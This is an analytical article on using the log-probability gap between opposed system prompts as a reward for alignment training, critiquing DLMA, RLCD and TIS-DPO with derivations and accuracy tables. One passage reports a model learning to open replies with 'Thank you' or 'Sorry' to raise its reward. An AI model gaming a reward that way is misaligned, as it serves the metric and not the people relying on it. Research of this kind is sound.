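# When the log-probability gap between a helpful and a harmful system prompt measures quality

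## How the prompt log-ratio is computed and what it measures

The prompt log-ratio is a score that a language model can give an answer without being trained to grade. A researcher writes two opposed instructions, such as "be harmless" and "be harmful", computes the answer's log-probability under each, and subtracts the second from the first. A high score means that the answer is much more probable under the good instruction than under the bad one. Researchers train models on such scores in place of human judgements of quality, which are expensive to collect.

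Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, found that the same formula agreed with human judgement about 80% of the time on answers the model had written itself, but barely beat chance on an existing dataset. Part of the reason is that the formula measures which of two prompts an answer probably came from, and so measures quality only indirectly.

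### Token probabilities, system prompts and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Scoring an answer that already exists takes no drawing at all. The software feeds the text in and reads off the probability of each token that actually follows. The probability of the whole answer is then the product of these numbers, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

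P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

Here y is the answer, y₁ is its first token, and the vertical bar means "given". If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.09. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes very small, so in practice the calculation uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the example gives −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the closer they are to zero, the more predictable the text is.

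A system prompt is a block of instructions placed before the conversation. Lambert's example is "You are a friendly chatbot who always responds in the style of a pirate." The model's predictions depend on this text, so it shifts the probability of every token after it without changing the model's parameters. One model with two system prompts therefore gives two different distributions over answers. Below, the positive model is the model under the positive prompt, and the negative model is the same model under the negative prompt.

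Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a user who writes "I hate my teacher" and an answer that so far reads "That is". One of their prompts tells the model to follow strict ethical guidelines, and the other permits any content. The next token "not" should be more probable under the strict prompt, and "good" should be more probable under the permissive one.

A reward, finally, is a number that training tries to push up. The usual way to get one for language models starts with preference pairs: people read two answers to the same question and mark one as better. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to give the better answer the higher number. The standard assumption, named after Bradley and Terry, turns two rewards into a probability of preference:

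P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, while a response whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred about 88% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

### The two formulas

Write x for the question, p₊ for the positive prompt and p₋ for the negative one. The prompt log-ratio of an answer is

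s(y) = log P(y | p₊, x) − log P(y | p₋, x)

and the pair score of two answers to the same question is

R(y₁, y₂) = s(y₁) − s(y₂).

Liu and colleagues count y₁ as the better answer when R is above zero. Computing R takes four scoring runs, one for each answer under each prompt. It involves no sampling, so the same inputs give the same score apart from small numerical differences.

If the negative prompt gives the tokens of the earlier three-token answer probabilities of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.9, the prompt log-ratio is log(0.5/0.25) = 0.69. All of it comes from the first token, because tokens that are equally probable under both prompts contribute nothing. A raw log-probability mostly reflects how ordinary a text is, so a cliché will score higher than a correct but unusual sentence. The main advantage of subtracting is that it removes whatever contributes equally under both prompts, which should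 include most of the grammar and subject matter.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues relied on this cancellation in an earlier system, *GeDi* (2020). They trained a small language model on movie reviews labeled positive or negative, and used the contrast between the two labels to steer a larger model. Text generated directly from the small model kept turning into movie reviews, whatever the opening. The contrast avoided this because a word like "cinematic" is likely under both labels and cancels out. The larger model could therefore continue the opening of a book chapter in the chosen tone and still sound like a book.

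The cancellation removes only what the two conditions share, so every difference between them stays in the score, wanted or not. Krause and colleagues had labelled data, which at least tied the two conditions to the attribute they cared about, but a pair of prompts has no such tie. An instruction to follow strict ethical guidelines may well make a model more formal, more wordy or more likely to use bullet points, as well as safer. Such style drift, meaning a change in wording, length or format that a prompt causes and that has no bearing on quality, contributes to the score in the same way as safety.

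### A test of where the answer came from

Suppose that somebody tosses a fair coin, puts the positive or the negative prompt in front of the model accordingly, and shows you only the answer. How likely is it that the coin chose the positive prompt? Bayes' rule, which tells how evidence changes odds, gives

P(positive | y) / P(negative | y) = P(y | p₊, x) / P(y | p₋, x) × P(positive) / P(negative).

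The last factor is 1 because the coin is fair. The logarithm of the remaining right-hand side is s(y), so the prompt log-ratio is exactly the log-odds that the answer came from the positive model, given that it came from one of the two. A score of 0 means even odds, 2 means an 88% chance, and −2 means a 12% chance. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no other test on the same text separates two known sources more reliably than one based on this score.

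The score indicates which of the two prompts an answer more likely came from, and its derivation does not involve quality. It ranks answers by quality only if the prompts change quality in the intended direction and any other properties they affect either stay roughly constant across the answers being compared or rise and fall with quality.

An experiment with personas shows that the log-ratio can reflect which prompt a text came from without measuring the text's quality. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct system prompts of the form "You are" followed by one of 22 characters, including a librarian, a professor, a pirate and a dragon. Each character wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. G. took the log-probability of each summary under its own character's prompt and subtracted its log-probability under the model's default Assistant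 character. The difference was large for the dragon and the pirate and close to zero for the librarian and the professor. A pirate's summary is easier to trace to its prompt than a librarian's, but it is no better as a summary. Across the 22 characters, the difference rose with the distance between the character and the Assistant in the model's internal activations (a correlation of 0.73).

Liu and colleagues argue that their pair score tracks quality, but their argument depends almost entirely on one assumption. They suppose that for any attribute, such as harmlessness, there are two prompts for which the probability that the next token improves the answer on that attribute equals the probability that the token wins a Bradley–Terry comparison between the prompts. If that holds at every token, summing over the answer makes the pair score equal to the difference in reward. But the assumption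 equates "more probable under the positive prompt" with "better", which is what they are trying to establish. They acknowledge that text the model didn't write may differ from the model's own in more than the attribute of interest, and that suitable prompts may then be hard to find.

There is a second argument for reading a log-ratio as a reward, and it comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Lambert gives the derivation. Start from a reference model and ask which model earns the most reward r without straying too far from the reference. The best one multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where β sets the price of straying, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

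r(y) = β [log P_trained(y) − log P_reference(y)] + a constant for the question,

and the constant drops out when two answers to one question are compared. The difference of log-probabilities in the brackets is the implicit reward. Put the positive model in the place of the trained one and the negative model in the place of the reference, and the prompt log-ratio appears.

This is correct, but it implies less than it seems to, because any two distributions over the same answers fit the formula. A pirate prompt and a librarian prompt also define a reward in this sense, but it rewards talking like a pirate. In DPO, human choices between answers determine which way the trained model moves away from the reference, whereas with prompts the direction depends on how the wording of the two prompts happens to affect the model.

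Two 2026 papers use the same kind of ratio in on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model on its own samples to match the same model when it is shown extra context. *RLCSD* (2026) contrasts a context that holds a correct solution with one that holds an incorrect solution, which is very close to a pair of opposed prompts. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare predictions made with feedback, such as a reference answer or a test result, to predictions made without it. They interpret the sum of the log-ratio over tokens as the amount by which the answer raises the log-probability of that feedback. This interpretation assumes that the predictions with and without feedback are consistent with a single joint distribution, which they call "a modeling interpretation rather than a property guaranteed by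 training."

The coin-toss reading doesn't need this assumption, because it treats the two prompts only as labels for two distributions. It therefore gives the odds that an answer came from the model with "be harmless" in its prompt, not the odds that the answer is harmless. Shen and colleagues also found that irrelevant text still affects the score under their stronger reading. On one programming problem, the word "import" and the stock phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" scored about as high as the choice of algorithm.

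### The average score of a source

The coin-toss reading assumes that one of the two prompted models wrote the answer. When a person or a different model wrote it, we can still compute the score and work out its average using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. KL(A, B) is the average of log A(y) − log B(y) over answers y drawn from A. It is never negative, is zero only when A and B are equal, and generally changes when A and B are swapped.

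For answers that the positive model writes, the average prompt log-ratio is the average of log P₊ − log P₋ over draws from P₊, and this is KL(positive, negative) by definition. It cannot fall below zero. For answers that the negative model writes, the same step gives −KL(negative, positive), which cannot rise above zero. So the score separates the two sources on average even if both prompts produce equally good answers, and even if the "positive" prompt backfires and produces worse ones. The measurements by G. are in effect estimates of the positive-model quantity, with a character in the place of the positive prompt and the Assistant in the place of the negative one. (They are only approximate, because the sampling settings made likely words somewhat likelier than the model's own probabilities would.)

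Now let a third source h write the answers. Add log h(y) to the average and take it away again:

average of s over h = average of [log h − log P₋] − average of [log h − log P₊]
= KL(h, negative) − KL(h, positive)

The score is positive when h is closer to the positive model and negative when it is closer to the negative one. The quality of h is not part of the calculation, so the score can have either sign whether h is excellent or dreadful. Vuong (1989), in *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses*, used the likelihood ratio to test which of two models is closer to the process that generated the data, even when neither model is right. Applied to a doctor's answers to medical questions, the test would show which prompted model writes more like the doctor. An excellent doctor with a blunt manner might well be closer to the model under the harmful prompt.

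Own text is text sampled from the model that does the scoring, and other-source text is text that people or a different model wrote. Own text doesn't always come from the positive or the negative model, because the scoring model can also answer with a neutral prompt or no special prompt. The formula for a third source applies to these answers exactly as it applies to human text, so the score measures which of the two prompted models they are nearer to, not which one wrote them. If the score does better on these answers than on human text, the reason must be some property of the text itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that text from a single model tends to be fairly uniform in everything except the attribute that the prompts vary. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on uniformity rather than authorship, so the score should do as well on equally uniform human text.

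### Why length matters

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the prompt log-ratio is too. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes the implicit reward the same way, as a sum of per-token log-probability differences. If each token's log-probability is 0.05 higher under the positive prompt than under the negative one, an answer scores 5 after 100 tokens and 20 after 400.

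Growth with length suits a test of source, because every token adds evidence. In the positive model's own answers, each token's expected contribution is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the average total never falls as the text gets longer. This growth is awkward for a reward, because extra evidence about the prompt doesn't make an answer better. The 400-token answer still beats an equally good 100-token answer by 15, and if the tokens lean the other way by the same amount, the short answer wins by 15. Length therefore amplifies any lean in the style, in either direction. The totals can get large enough that Liu and colleagues cut the pair score off at −40 and 40 before training on it.

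An obvious fix is to average over tokens instead of summing. Krause and colleagues divided by length because they found that it made generation more robust, and Lambert describes SimPO, a relative of DPO that also averages log-probabilities. But the average is no longer a log-odds, and a harmful sentence can have little effect on it in a long, otherwise bland answer. If one such sentence lowers the total by 5, it lowers the average by 0.1 in a 50-token answer but by only 0.01 in a 500-token answer.

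### An invented example: safe answers and formal answers

A made-up example shows how style can outweigh quality in the score. Suppose answers differ only in whether they are safe or unsafe, which affects quality, and whether they are formal or casual, which does not. Under the positive prompt, an answer is safe with probability 0.9 and formal with probability 0.95. Under the negative prompt, both probabilities are 0.5. The two traits are independent under each prompt, so their contributions to the score add.

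| Answer | From safety | From formality | Prompt log-ratio | Chance that the positive model wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, formal | +0.59 | +0.64 | +1.23 | 77% |
| Unsafe, formal | −1.61 | +0.64 | −0.97 | 28% |
| Safe, casual | +0.59 | −2.30 | −1.71 | 15% |
| Unsafe, casual | −1.61 | −2.30 | −3.91 | 2% |

The log-ratio ranks the unsafe formal answer above the safe casual one, even though the safe casual answer is better. The ranking is correct about which model each answer more likely came from. The positive prompt yields unsafe answers 10% of the time and casual ones only 5% of the time, so casualness is the stronger sign that the negative model produced the answer.

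Even with the same prompts, model and formula, how much this lowers accuracy depends on which answers are paired. When a safe answer is paired with an unsafe one, the score gets the pair wrong only if the safe answer is casual and the unsafe one is formal. If 95% of answers are formal, regardless of safety, this happens in 0.05 × 0.95 of the pairs, and accuracy is about 95%. If half are formal, again regardless of safety, it happens in a quarter of the pairs, and accuracy falls to 75%. If all the safe answers are casual and all the unsafe ones are formal, accuracy is zero.

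These accuracies are also AUC values. The AUC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of zero means the score separates safe from unsafe answers perfectly but ranks the unsafe ones higher.

Accuracy is even higher, at 97.5%, when the safe answer comes from the positive model and the unsafe one from the negative model. The score then ranks a pair wrongly only if the safe answer is casual (probability 0.05) and the unsafe one is formal (0.5). Someone who tested the score only on such pairs would have little reason to suspect that it gives formality more weight than safety.

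The averages are misleading in the same way. A source whose answers are always safe and casual averages −1.71, which is lower than the negative model's own average of −1.34, even though half of that model's answers are unsafe. A source whose answers are always formal but unsafe half the time averages +0.13.

In this example, the score can still work on text from other sources. Suppose people wrote all the answers in a casual style. Every score is then negative, and the answers look nothing like the positive model's usual output. But the casual style lowers both scores in each pair by the same 2.30, so subtracting one from the other cancels its effect, and the pair score ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one. This also holds for any mixture of styles if the negative prompt is rewritten to give formal answers 95% of the time, as the positive prompt does.

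## DLMA: one score tested on a model's own answers and on an existing dataset

Liu and colleagues built DLMA (direct large model alignment) on an earlier method, RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), by Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023). RLCD has a language model answer each question twice, once under a positive prompt and once under a negative one, and labels the positive prompt's answer as better without anybody reading either. DLMA keeps the paired answers and adds the pair score to check how much to trust each label.

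### Labels that come from the prompt

The usual alternative at the time was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model answers a question twice under the same prompt and a judge model is asked in words which answer is better. Yang and colleagues objected that two answers sampled this way are often about equally good, which makes the judge's choice very noisy. Opposed prompts make the answers differ more in quality, so the label should be right more often.

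They tested this by having a judge model relabel their contrasted pairs. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the prompt labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons when LLaMA-7B was the judge, and in 54.6% when LLaMA-30B was. A model seems able to write a better and a worse answer on request at a smaller size than it needs to tell them apart.

Each prompt is a short phrase in parentheses, placed between the word "Assistant" and the colon before the answer, for example "(law-abiding, ethical response)" against "(illegal, unethical response)". Yang and colleagues wrote 16 such pairs for harmlessness and kept the two phrases in each pair as alike as they could, so that the answers would differ in little besides the target attribute. The style of the answers still drifted in early runs, when the phrases often mentioned politeness. Training soon led the model to open most responses with "Thank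 you" or "Sorry", which was an easy way to raise the reward, so they removed many of the mentions of politeness.

RLCD then trains a preference model on the labels, and this model turns out to be a close relative of the pair score. Suppose you have two answers, one from each prompt, in unknown order. By Bayes' rule, the odds that y₁ is the positive prompt's answer are

P(y₁ | p₊, x) P(y₂ | p₋, x) / [P(y₂ | p₊, x) P(y₁ | p₋, x)],

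and the logarithm of this is R(y₁, y₂), the pair score. Since RLCD's labels record only which prompt wrote which answer, the best prediction that a preference model can learn from them is the pair score, or a blend of pair scores when the phrases vary. RLCD estimates from samples what DLMA reads off directly.

Yang and colleagues compared their preference models with human labels on 2,000 existing pairs, which was also a rough early test of the pair score on text from other sources. The models trained on data from LLaMA-7B agreed with people 52.4% of the time on harmlessness and 64.4% on helpfulness. With data from LLaMA-30B, agreement was 55.9% on harmlessness and 66.7% on helpfulness.

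### How DLMA generates, scores and trains

Liu and colleagues tuned the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2 to follow instructions, using Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions with answers. The tuned model answers each question under the positive and the negative prompt, sampling at temperature 1, which leaves its token probabilities unchanged. The same model then computes the pair score using the same two prompts.

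The sentences about strict ethical guidelines in the previous section are the paper's illustration. For the main experiments, the paper lists short phrases in the style of RLCD: "(law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response)" and "(illegal, unethical, toxic response)", or, for helpfulness, "(giving a helpful response)" and "(giving an unhelpful response)". These are placed in the assistant's turn, directly before the answer. Liu and colleagues also tried much longer instructions, including a ten-point code of conduct, and report similar effects.

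Training uses DPO with one extra term. Let d be the implicit reward of the positive prompt's answer minus that of the negative prompt's answer, with β left out. The loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(0.1 d − 0.2 R), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

and R is the pair score after clamping to the range from −40 to 40. Plain DPO has no R in it. Here R acts as a margin: the bracket reaches zero only when d is twice the pair score, so a pair that scores 10 calls for a gap of 20, and one that scores 40 calls for a gap of 80. Without the clamp, a few extreme pairs would demand still more.

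The score changes only how strongly each pair affects training and never reverses the pair's label. At the start of training, d is zero and a pair's effect on the model is proportional to σ(0.2 R), which is 0.5 for a score of 0, 0.88 for a score of 10 and 0.12 for a score of −10. When the score favors the negative prompt's answer, the pair has little effect, but training still moves the model very slightly toward the positive prompt's answer. DLMA therefore learns in the same direction as RLCD.

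The score seems to help. On questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about harmful requests, GPT-4 judged the 7B DLMA model better than an RLCD model in 43% of comparisons and worse in 25%, with ties in the rest. DLMA won 30% and lost 17% against a version trained without the score, and won 53% and lost 24% against a version whose paired answers both came from the same prompt. So generating the answers under opposed prompts made more difference than scoring them.

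I think the 30% to 17% result is only limited evidence that the score measures quality, because the margin also makes training move the model further from its starting point than plain DPO does. Training with a constant margin, or with the same margins shuffled among the pairs, would show how much of the gain depends on the scores being right.

### The accuracy table

To test the score directly, Liu and colleagues applied it to the answers already in PKU-SafeRLHF and to pairs generated from the dataset's questions under the opposed prompts. They counted how often the sign of the pair score agreed with GPT-4's choice and with a human choice. The human choices were the dataset's own labels for the original answers and new labels on a sample of 1,000 for the generated pairs. They ran the same test with judges of several sizes.

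| Method | Original answers, GPT-4 | Original answers, people | Generated answers, GPT-4 | Generated answers, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair score, Llama-2 7B | 53.8% | 51.0% | 77.4% | 79.4% |
| Pair score, Llama-2 13B | 54.4% | 53.6% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| Judge, Llama-2 7B | 51.8% | 52.2% | 55.5% | 56.8% |
| Judge, Llama-2 13B | 55.6% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 60.6% |
| Judge, Llama-2 70B | 64.8% | 62.3% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
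| Judge, GPT-4 | 100% | 85.2% | 100% | 87.4% |

The jump of 27 or 28 points in agreement with people is far too large to be chance, since the sampling error on 1,000 pairs is about 2.5 points either way. The use of different human raters for the two sets can't explain it, because GPT-4 judged both sets and the same gap appears in its columns. Judges of the same size as the scoring model stay between 50% and 61% throughout. On the generated pairs, the 7B model's score beats the 70B judge by 13 points.

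The paper describes a single labeled sample of 1,000 pairs and doesn't specify which of the two models wrote it, so it's unclear whether "own text" applies to both. If both models scored the same pairs, one of them scored text written by the other, a related model, and did just as well.

These are also small models from 2023 and weak judges. A strong current model would be much harder to beat, as the GPT-4 row suggests. Liu and colleagues repeated the training on Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B with similar gains, but they tested accuracy only on Llama-2.

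They also grouped the generated pairs by score and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's answer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 preferred it in 35% of pairs scoring between 0 and 10, and in 80% of pairs scoring above 30. GPT-4 could also call a tie, so the 35% doesn't necessarily mean that the negative prompt's answer usually won. On the original answers, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 was about the same in every score band.

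### The derivation assumes most of its conclusion

The token-by-token assumption described earlier can be put in symbols. Let r_t be the reward of the first t tokens of an answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that the answer is better with token t than without it is

e^(r_t) / (e^(r_t) + e^(r_(t−1))).

Now let a be the probability of that token under the positive prompt and b its probability under the negative prompt. Liu and colleagues put the two log-probabilities into the same formula, which gives a / (a + b), and assume that some pair of prompts makes the two expressions equal. Equal probabilities mean equal odds, so

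log a − log b = r_t − r_(t−1).

Summing over the tokens cancels every intermediate reward. The left side becomes the prompt log-ratio of the answer, and the right side becomes the reward of the whole answer minus the reward of an empty one. Subtracting the same expression for a second answer cancels the empty answer's reward and leaves R(y₁, y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂).

The algebra is correct, but the displayed equation only takes the logarithm of the assumption, and the rest is addition. The derivation's only support for treating the reward in that equation as harmlessness is the example of the hated teacher. The derivation also assumes that suitable prompts exist, but this doesn't guarantee that the phrases in parentheses are among them.

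GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's answer in only 80% of pairs scoring above 30. If the pair score were a Bradley–Terry reward difference, as assumed, an answer ahead by 10 would win 99.995% of the time, and one ahead by 30 would virtually always win. The score bands support only the much weaker claim that, on these pairs, a higher score goes with a better chance of winning.

### Recovering the source may be enough

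The score is exactly calibrated for predicting which prompt produced an answer, for both single answers and pairs. In a pair with one answer from each prompt, the probability that the higher-scoring answer came from the positive prompt is 1 / (1 + e^−|R|), provided that sampling and scoring use the same probabilities. That is 95% for a score of 3 and 99.3% for a score of 5. Many of the generated pairs have scores in the tens, where a positive sign is hardly more than a record of which prompt produced which answer.

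The 79.4% agreement might therefore reflect only which prompt produced each answer. If people prefer the positive prompt's answer in 79% of pairs, a score that perfectly identified the source, and had no other connection to quality, would agree with them 79% of the time. So would RLCD's label, which always favors the positive prompt's answer. The accuracy table omits this obvious baseline, so readers can't tell whether the sign of the score adds anything to knowing the prompt.

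The paper's examples show how an answer can repeat wording from the prompt that produced it. In the two highest-scoring examples, at 29.9 and 50.2, the user wants to break up a marriage or embarrass somebody. The answers produced with the negative prompt contain the phrases "able to generate content" and "generating content that embarrasses them", which resemble the longer negative prompt's statement that the model can generate any kind of content. These answers are worse than the ones they are paired with, but repeating the prompt's wording would raise the pair score just as much if they were harmless.

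In a contrasting example, the model was asked for the easiest way to make someone cry. Under the positive prompt, it suggested telling the person that you never loved them, and under the negative prompt, it suggested cutting onions. The pair score of −6.0 correctly favored the onion answer as less harmful, but was wrong about which prompt produced each answer.

The score bands are better evidence than the accuracy table here. At a score of 10 the source is already almost certain, so a rise in GPT-4's preference beyond that point can't come from recovering the source more reliably. The size of the score must correlate with something else that GPT-4 rewards. This could be harmlessness. It could also be length, because longer answers can accumulate larger scores and GPT-4 was told to rate "level of detail" along with harmlessness and helpfulness. Pairs with small scores may also be similar,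 and so end in more ties.

### Two answers from the same prompt

As a control, Liu and colleagues sampled both answers from the same model under the same prompt, then scored them with the opposed prompts as before. The score therefore could not reflect a difference in which prompt produced each answer. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still rose with the pair score.

This result is the paper's strongest evidence that the score measures quality. The contrast between the prompts picks up differences that affect GPT-4's judgments, even when neither prompt was used to generate the answers. The result also makes the comparison with the original dataset fairer, because both answers in that dataset came from an ordinary prompt too.

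Liu and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether the model itself generated the text. The control is too weak to support that conclusion. It shows a trend across bands, with no accuracy figure or human labels to compare with the 79.4% and 51.0%, and it doesn't hold length fixed. Even if the trend is real, it could correspond to an accuracy of, say, 60%, in which case a good part of the gap between those two figures would come from the opposed prompts and not from who wrote the text.

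### Who wrote the original answers

Language models wrote the original answers in PKU-SafeRLHF. Liu and colleagues cite *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) as the source of the dataset. According to that paper, people wrote most of the provocative questions, a model called Alpaca-7B wrote the answers, and crowdworkers then compared the answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the wider project, in which the answers came from whichever model was in training at the time, beginning with Alpaca-7B.

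Alpaca-7B is the first-generation LLaMA-7B tuned on the Alpaca data, and the scoring model in DLMA is Llama-2 tuned on the same data. It is hard to think of two different models that are more closely related. If the score fails on text from other sources because the style is unfamiliar, Alpaca-7B's answers should be among the least likely to cause that failure.

Models also wrote both candidate answers in the paper's second dataset, HH (helpful and harmless). For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers converse with Anthropic's models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each step the crowdworker chose between two responses, picking the more harmful one when the task was to provoke bad behavior. The flat score bands that Liu and colleagues found on the original harmlessness data in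 both PKU-SafeRLHF and HH are therefore evidence about text from other models, not direct evidence about human writing.

The paper's explanation is that text from another source differs in more than the target attribute. Where the answers came from also casts doubt on this explanation. In the first BeaverTails release, both answers in a pair came from Alpaca-7B under the same settings, and habits that both answers share largely drop out of the pair score. The explanation therefore works only if Alpaca-7B's answers to a single question vary more, in ways unrelated to harm, than the Llama-2 model's answers do.

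Sampling temperature may explain why the score does badly on the existing dataset. Ji and colleagues sampled its answers at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens more frequent, to get varied answers. DLMA samples at 1. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), who produced a later version of the dataset, warn in *PKU-SafeRLHF* that raising the temperature can lead to garbled and meaningless text, and they report 32% less garbled or unclear content than in BeaverTails. Odd tokens add to the log-ratio like any others, and there is no reason to expect their contribution to track harm. If this is what went wrong, then the temperature hurt the score more than the change of author did, and the score should also do badly on its own model's text at 1.5, which would be easy to test.

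On HH, RLCD's preference models, which approximate the pair score, were near chance on harmlessness but reached 64% to 67% on helpfulness. Anthropic's models wrote the answers in both cases, so this kind of contrast doesn't always fail on text from another source. Length may be part of the reason. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the model trained with RLCD produced a long paragraph, while a baseline trained only on the positive prompt's answers replied "The light bulb." A contrast that favors fuller answers could match human judgments of helpfulness on text from almost any source, but it would be of little use for detecting harm.

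### Whether the original pairs are simply harder

Two samples from one model under one prompt will often be about equally harmful. In the first BeaverTails release, 57% of the answers were unsafe and 43% safe. If the safety of each answer were independent, fewer than half of the pairs would contain one safe and one unsafe answer. Answers to the same question are surely more alike than that, so the actual share is probably lower. In the remaining pairs, the raters had to rank two safe answers or two unsafe ones.

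Crowdworkers found it difficult to judge which of two answers was more harmless. Ji and colleagues report that they agreed on this only 61% of the time, compared with 82% on whether an answer was safe. Dai and colleagues report 67% agreement for their safety labels. If raters make independent errors at equal rates, agreement of 61% to 67% means that each is right roughly 73% to 79% of the time. Even a score that always ranked answers correctly would match a single rater's labels no more often than that. The models these groups trained on the labels to predict harm ranked 70% to 76% of held-out pairs correctly.

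A fair benchmark for the original answers is therefore about 75%, and 51% and 53.6% are still far below it. The labels contain a signal that a trained 7B model can learn, but the pair score captures almost none of it.

The judges in the accuracy table give another handle on difficulty. Measured against people, every judge did better on the generated pairs, but only by 2 to 7 points. GPT-4, the only strong judge of the lot, went from 85.2% to 87.4%. A general difference in difficulty should have shown up there, and it is tiny beside the 27 or 28 points that the pair score gained. (GPT-4's 85.2% is also higher than the raters' agreement with each other would lead one to expect. Perhaps the tested pairs were clearer than average, for instance because ties dropped out, which would make the score's failure on them more striking.)

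However, how hard a pair is for a judge can differ from how hard it is for the pair score. A judge can notice one dangerous sentence, while the score adds up hundreds of small differences, which opposed prompts enlarge. Pairs generated with the two prompts could therefore be far easier for the score than pairs from the existing dataset, even if both are equally easy for GPT-4.

The later version of PKU-SafeRLHF offers a way to separate these explanations. An Ecosyste.ms project log dates its release to June 2024, too late for the original DLMA experiments. Its answers come from three models tuned on the Alpaca data, built on LLaMA, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The Llama-2 model was built the same way as DLMA's 7B scorer. The questions, sampling procedure and rater instructions are the same for all three. If authorship matters, DLMA's scorer should do clearly better on pairs from the Llama-2 model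 than on pairs from the other two. If it does equally badly on all three, the 80% was due more to the opposed prompts than to the similarity between the answers and the scorer's own text.

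## TIS-DPO: prompted contrasts compared with trained ones

The DLMA accuracy table compares a prompted score with judges. Later the same year, *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead compared prompted scores with the same kind of score computed from trained models. It used the log-ratio between two contrasting models to set each token's weight in training. On existing preference data, creating the contrast with a pair of opposed prompts barely helped, while training two models on the preferences helped a great deal.

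TIS-DPO is not an independent check on DLMA, because its twelve authors include all eight DLMA authors. Both papers attribute the prompts' failure to the same cause.

### From log-ratio to token weight

Plain DPO treats an answer as a single unit, so a bad sentence inside the winning answer gets the same upward push as the good sentences around it. TIS-DPO (the first three letters stand for token-level importance sampling) gives each token its own weight:

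w = e^(μc), where c = log π₊(token) − log π₋(token), cut off at −0.5 and 1.5

Here π₊ is a model that favors good tokens and π₋ is one that favors bad tokens. The sign μ is 1 in winning answers and −1 in losing ones. A token with probability 0.5 under π₊ and 0.25 under π₋ has c = 0.69, so its weight is 2 in a winning answer and 0.5 in a losing one. A token with the same probability under both models has a weight of 1 in either kind of answer. The cut-offs keep the weights between 0.61 and 4.48 in winning answers and between 0.22 and 1.65 in losing ones.

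The rest is close to DPO. For each token, the loss subtracts the log-probability under the starting model from the log-probability under the model in training, then multiplies the difference by the token's weight. It adds up the results for each answer and compares the two totals. The loss also includes a correction based on KL divergence, but dropping it barely changed the results.

Because the weights are always positive, the human label still determines which answer the model moves toward, and the contrast only sets how much each token counts within an answer. An uninformative contrast should therefore do about as well as giving every token a weight of 1, or a little worse because it adds noise. Length is also less of a concern than with the pair score, because a token's weight doesn't grow with the length of the answer.

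### Three sources of contrast

Liu and colleagues get the two models in three ways. The first, which takes the least compute, is to give one model two opposing prompts, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant". The second is to fine-tune one copy of the model on the winning answers in the dataset and another copy on the losing answers. The third is to run DPO twice, once as usual and once with the winning and losing answers swapped.

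The coin-toss reading of the log-ratio also applies to the fine-tuned pair. Its log-ratio estimates the odds that a text came from the winning answers rather than the losing ones. This still only identifies the source, but people sorted the answers by quality, so for text like that in the dataset, identifying the source is nearly the same as judging quality. With prompts, the two are the same only if the wording happens to separate good text from bad.

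The prompted contrast also needs an attribute that can be described in words. Liu and colleagues tested all three contrasts on harmlessness and helpfulness, but left the prompted contrast out of their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts because they found it hard to write opposing prompts for good and bad summaries.

### Results on existing answers

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH, the two datasets from the DLMA paper. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained with plain DPO. The table gives the share of comparisons that the weighted version won.

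| Contrast | Llama-2, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2, HH | Mistral, PKU-SafeRLHF | Mistral, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed prompts | 49.4% | 52.4% | 48.9% | 47.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 66.7% | 69.4% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| DPO, forwards and in reverse | 79.3% | 83.8% | 80.5% | 85.4% |

The TIS-DPO paper also uses the Llama Guard model to classify answers to a set of harmful requests as safe or unsafe. For Mistral trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard classified 81.2% of answers as safe after plain DPO, 80.1% with prompted weights, and 98.7% with DPO-trained weights.

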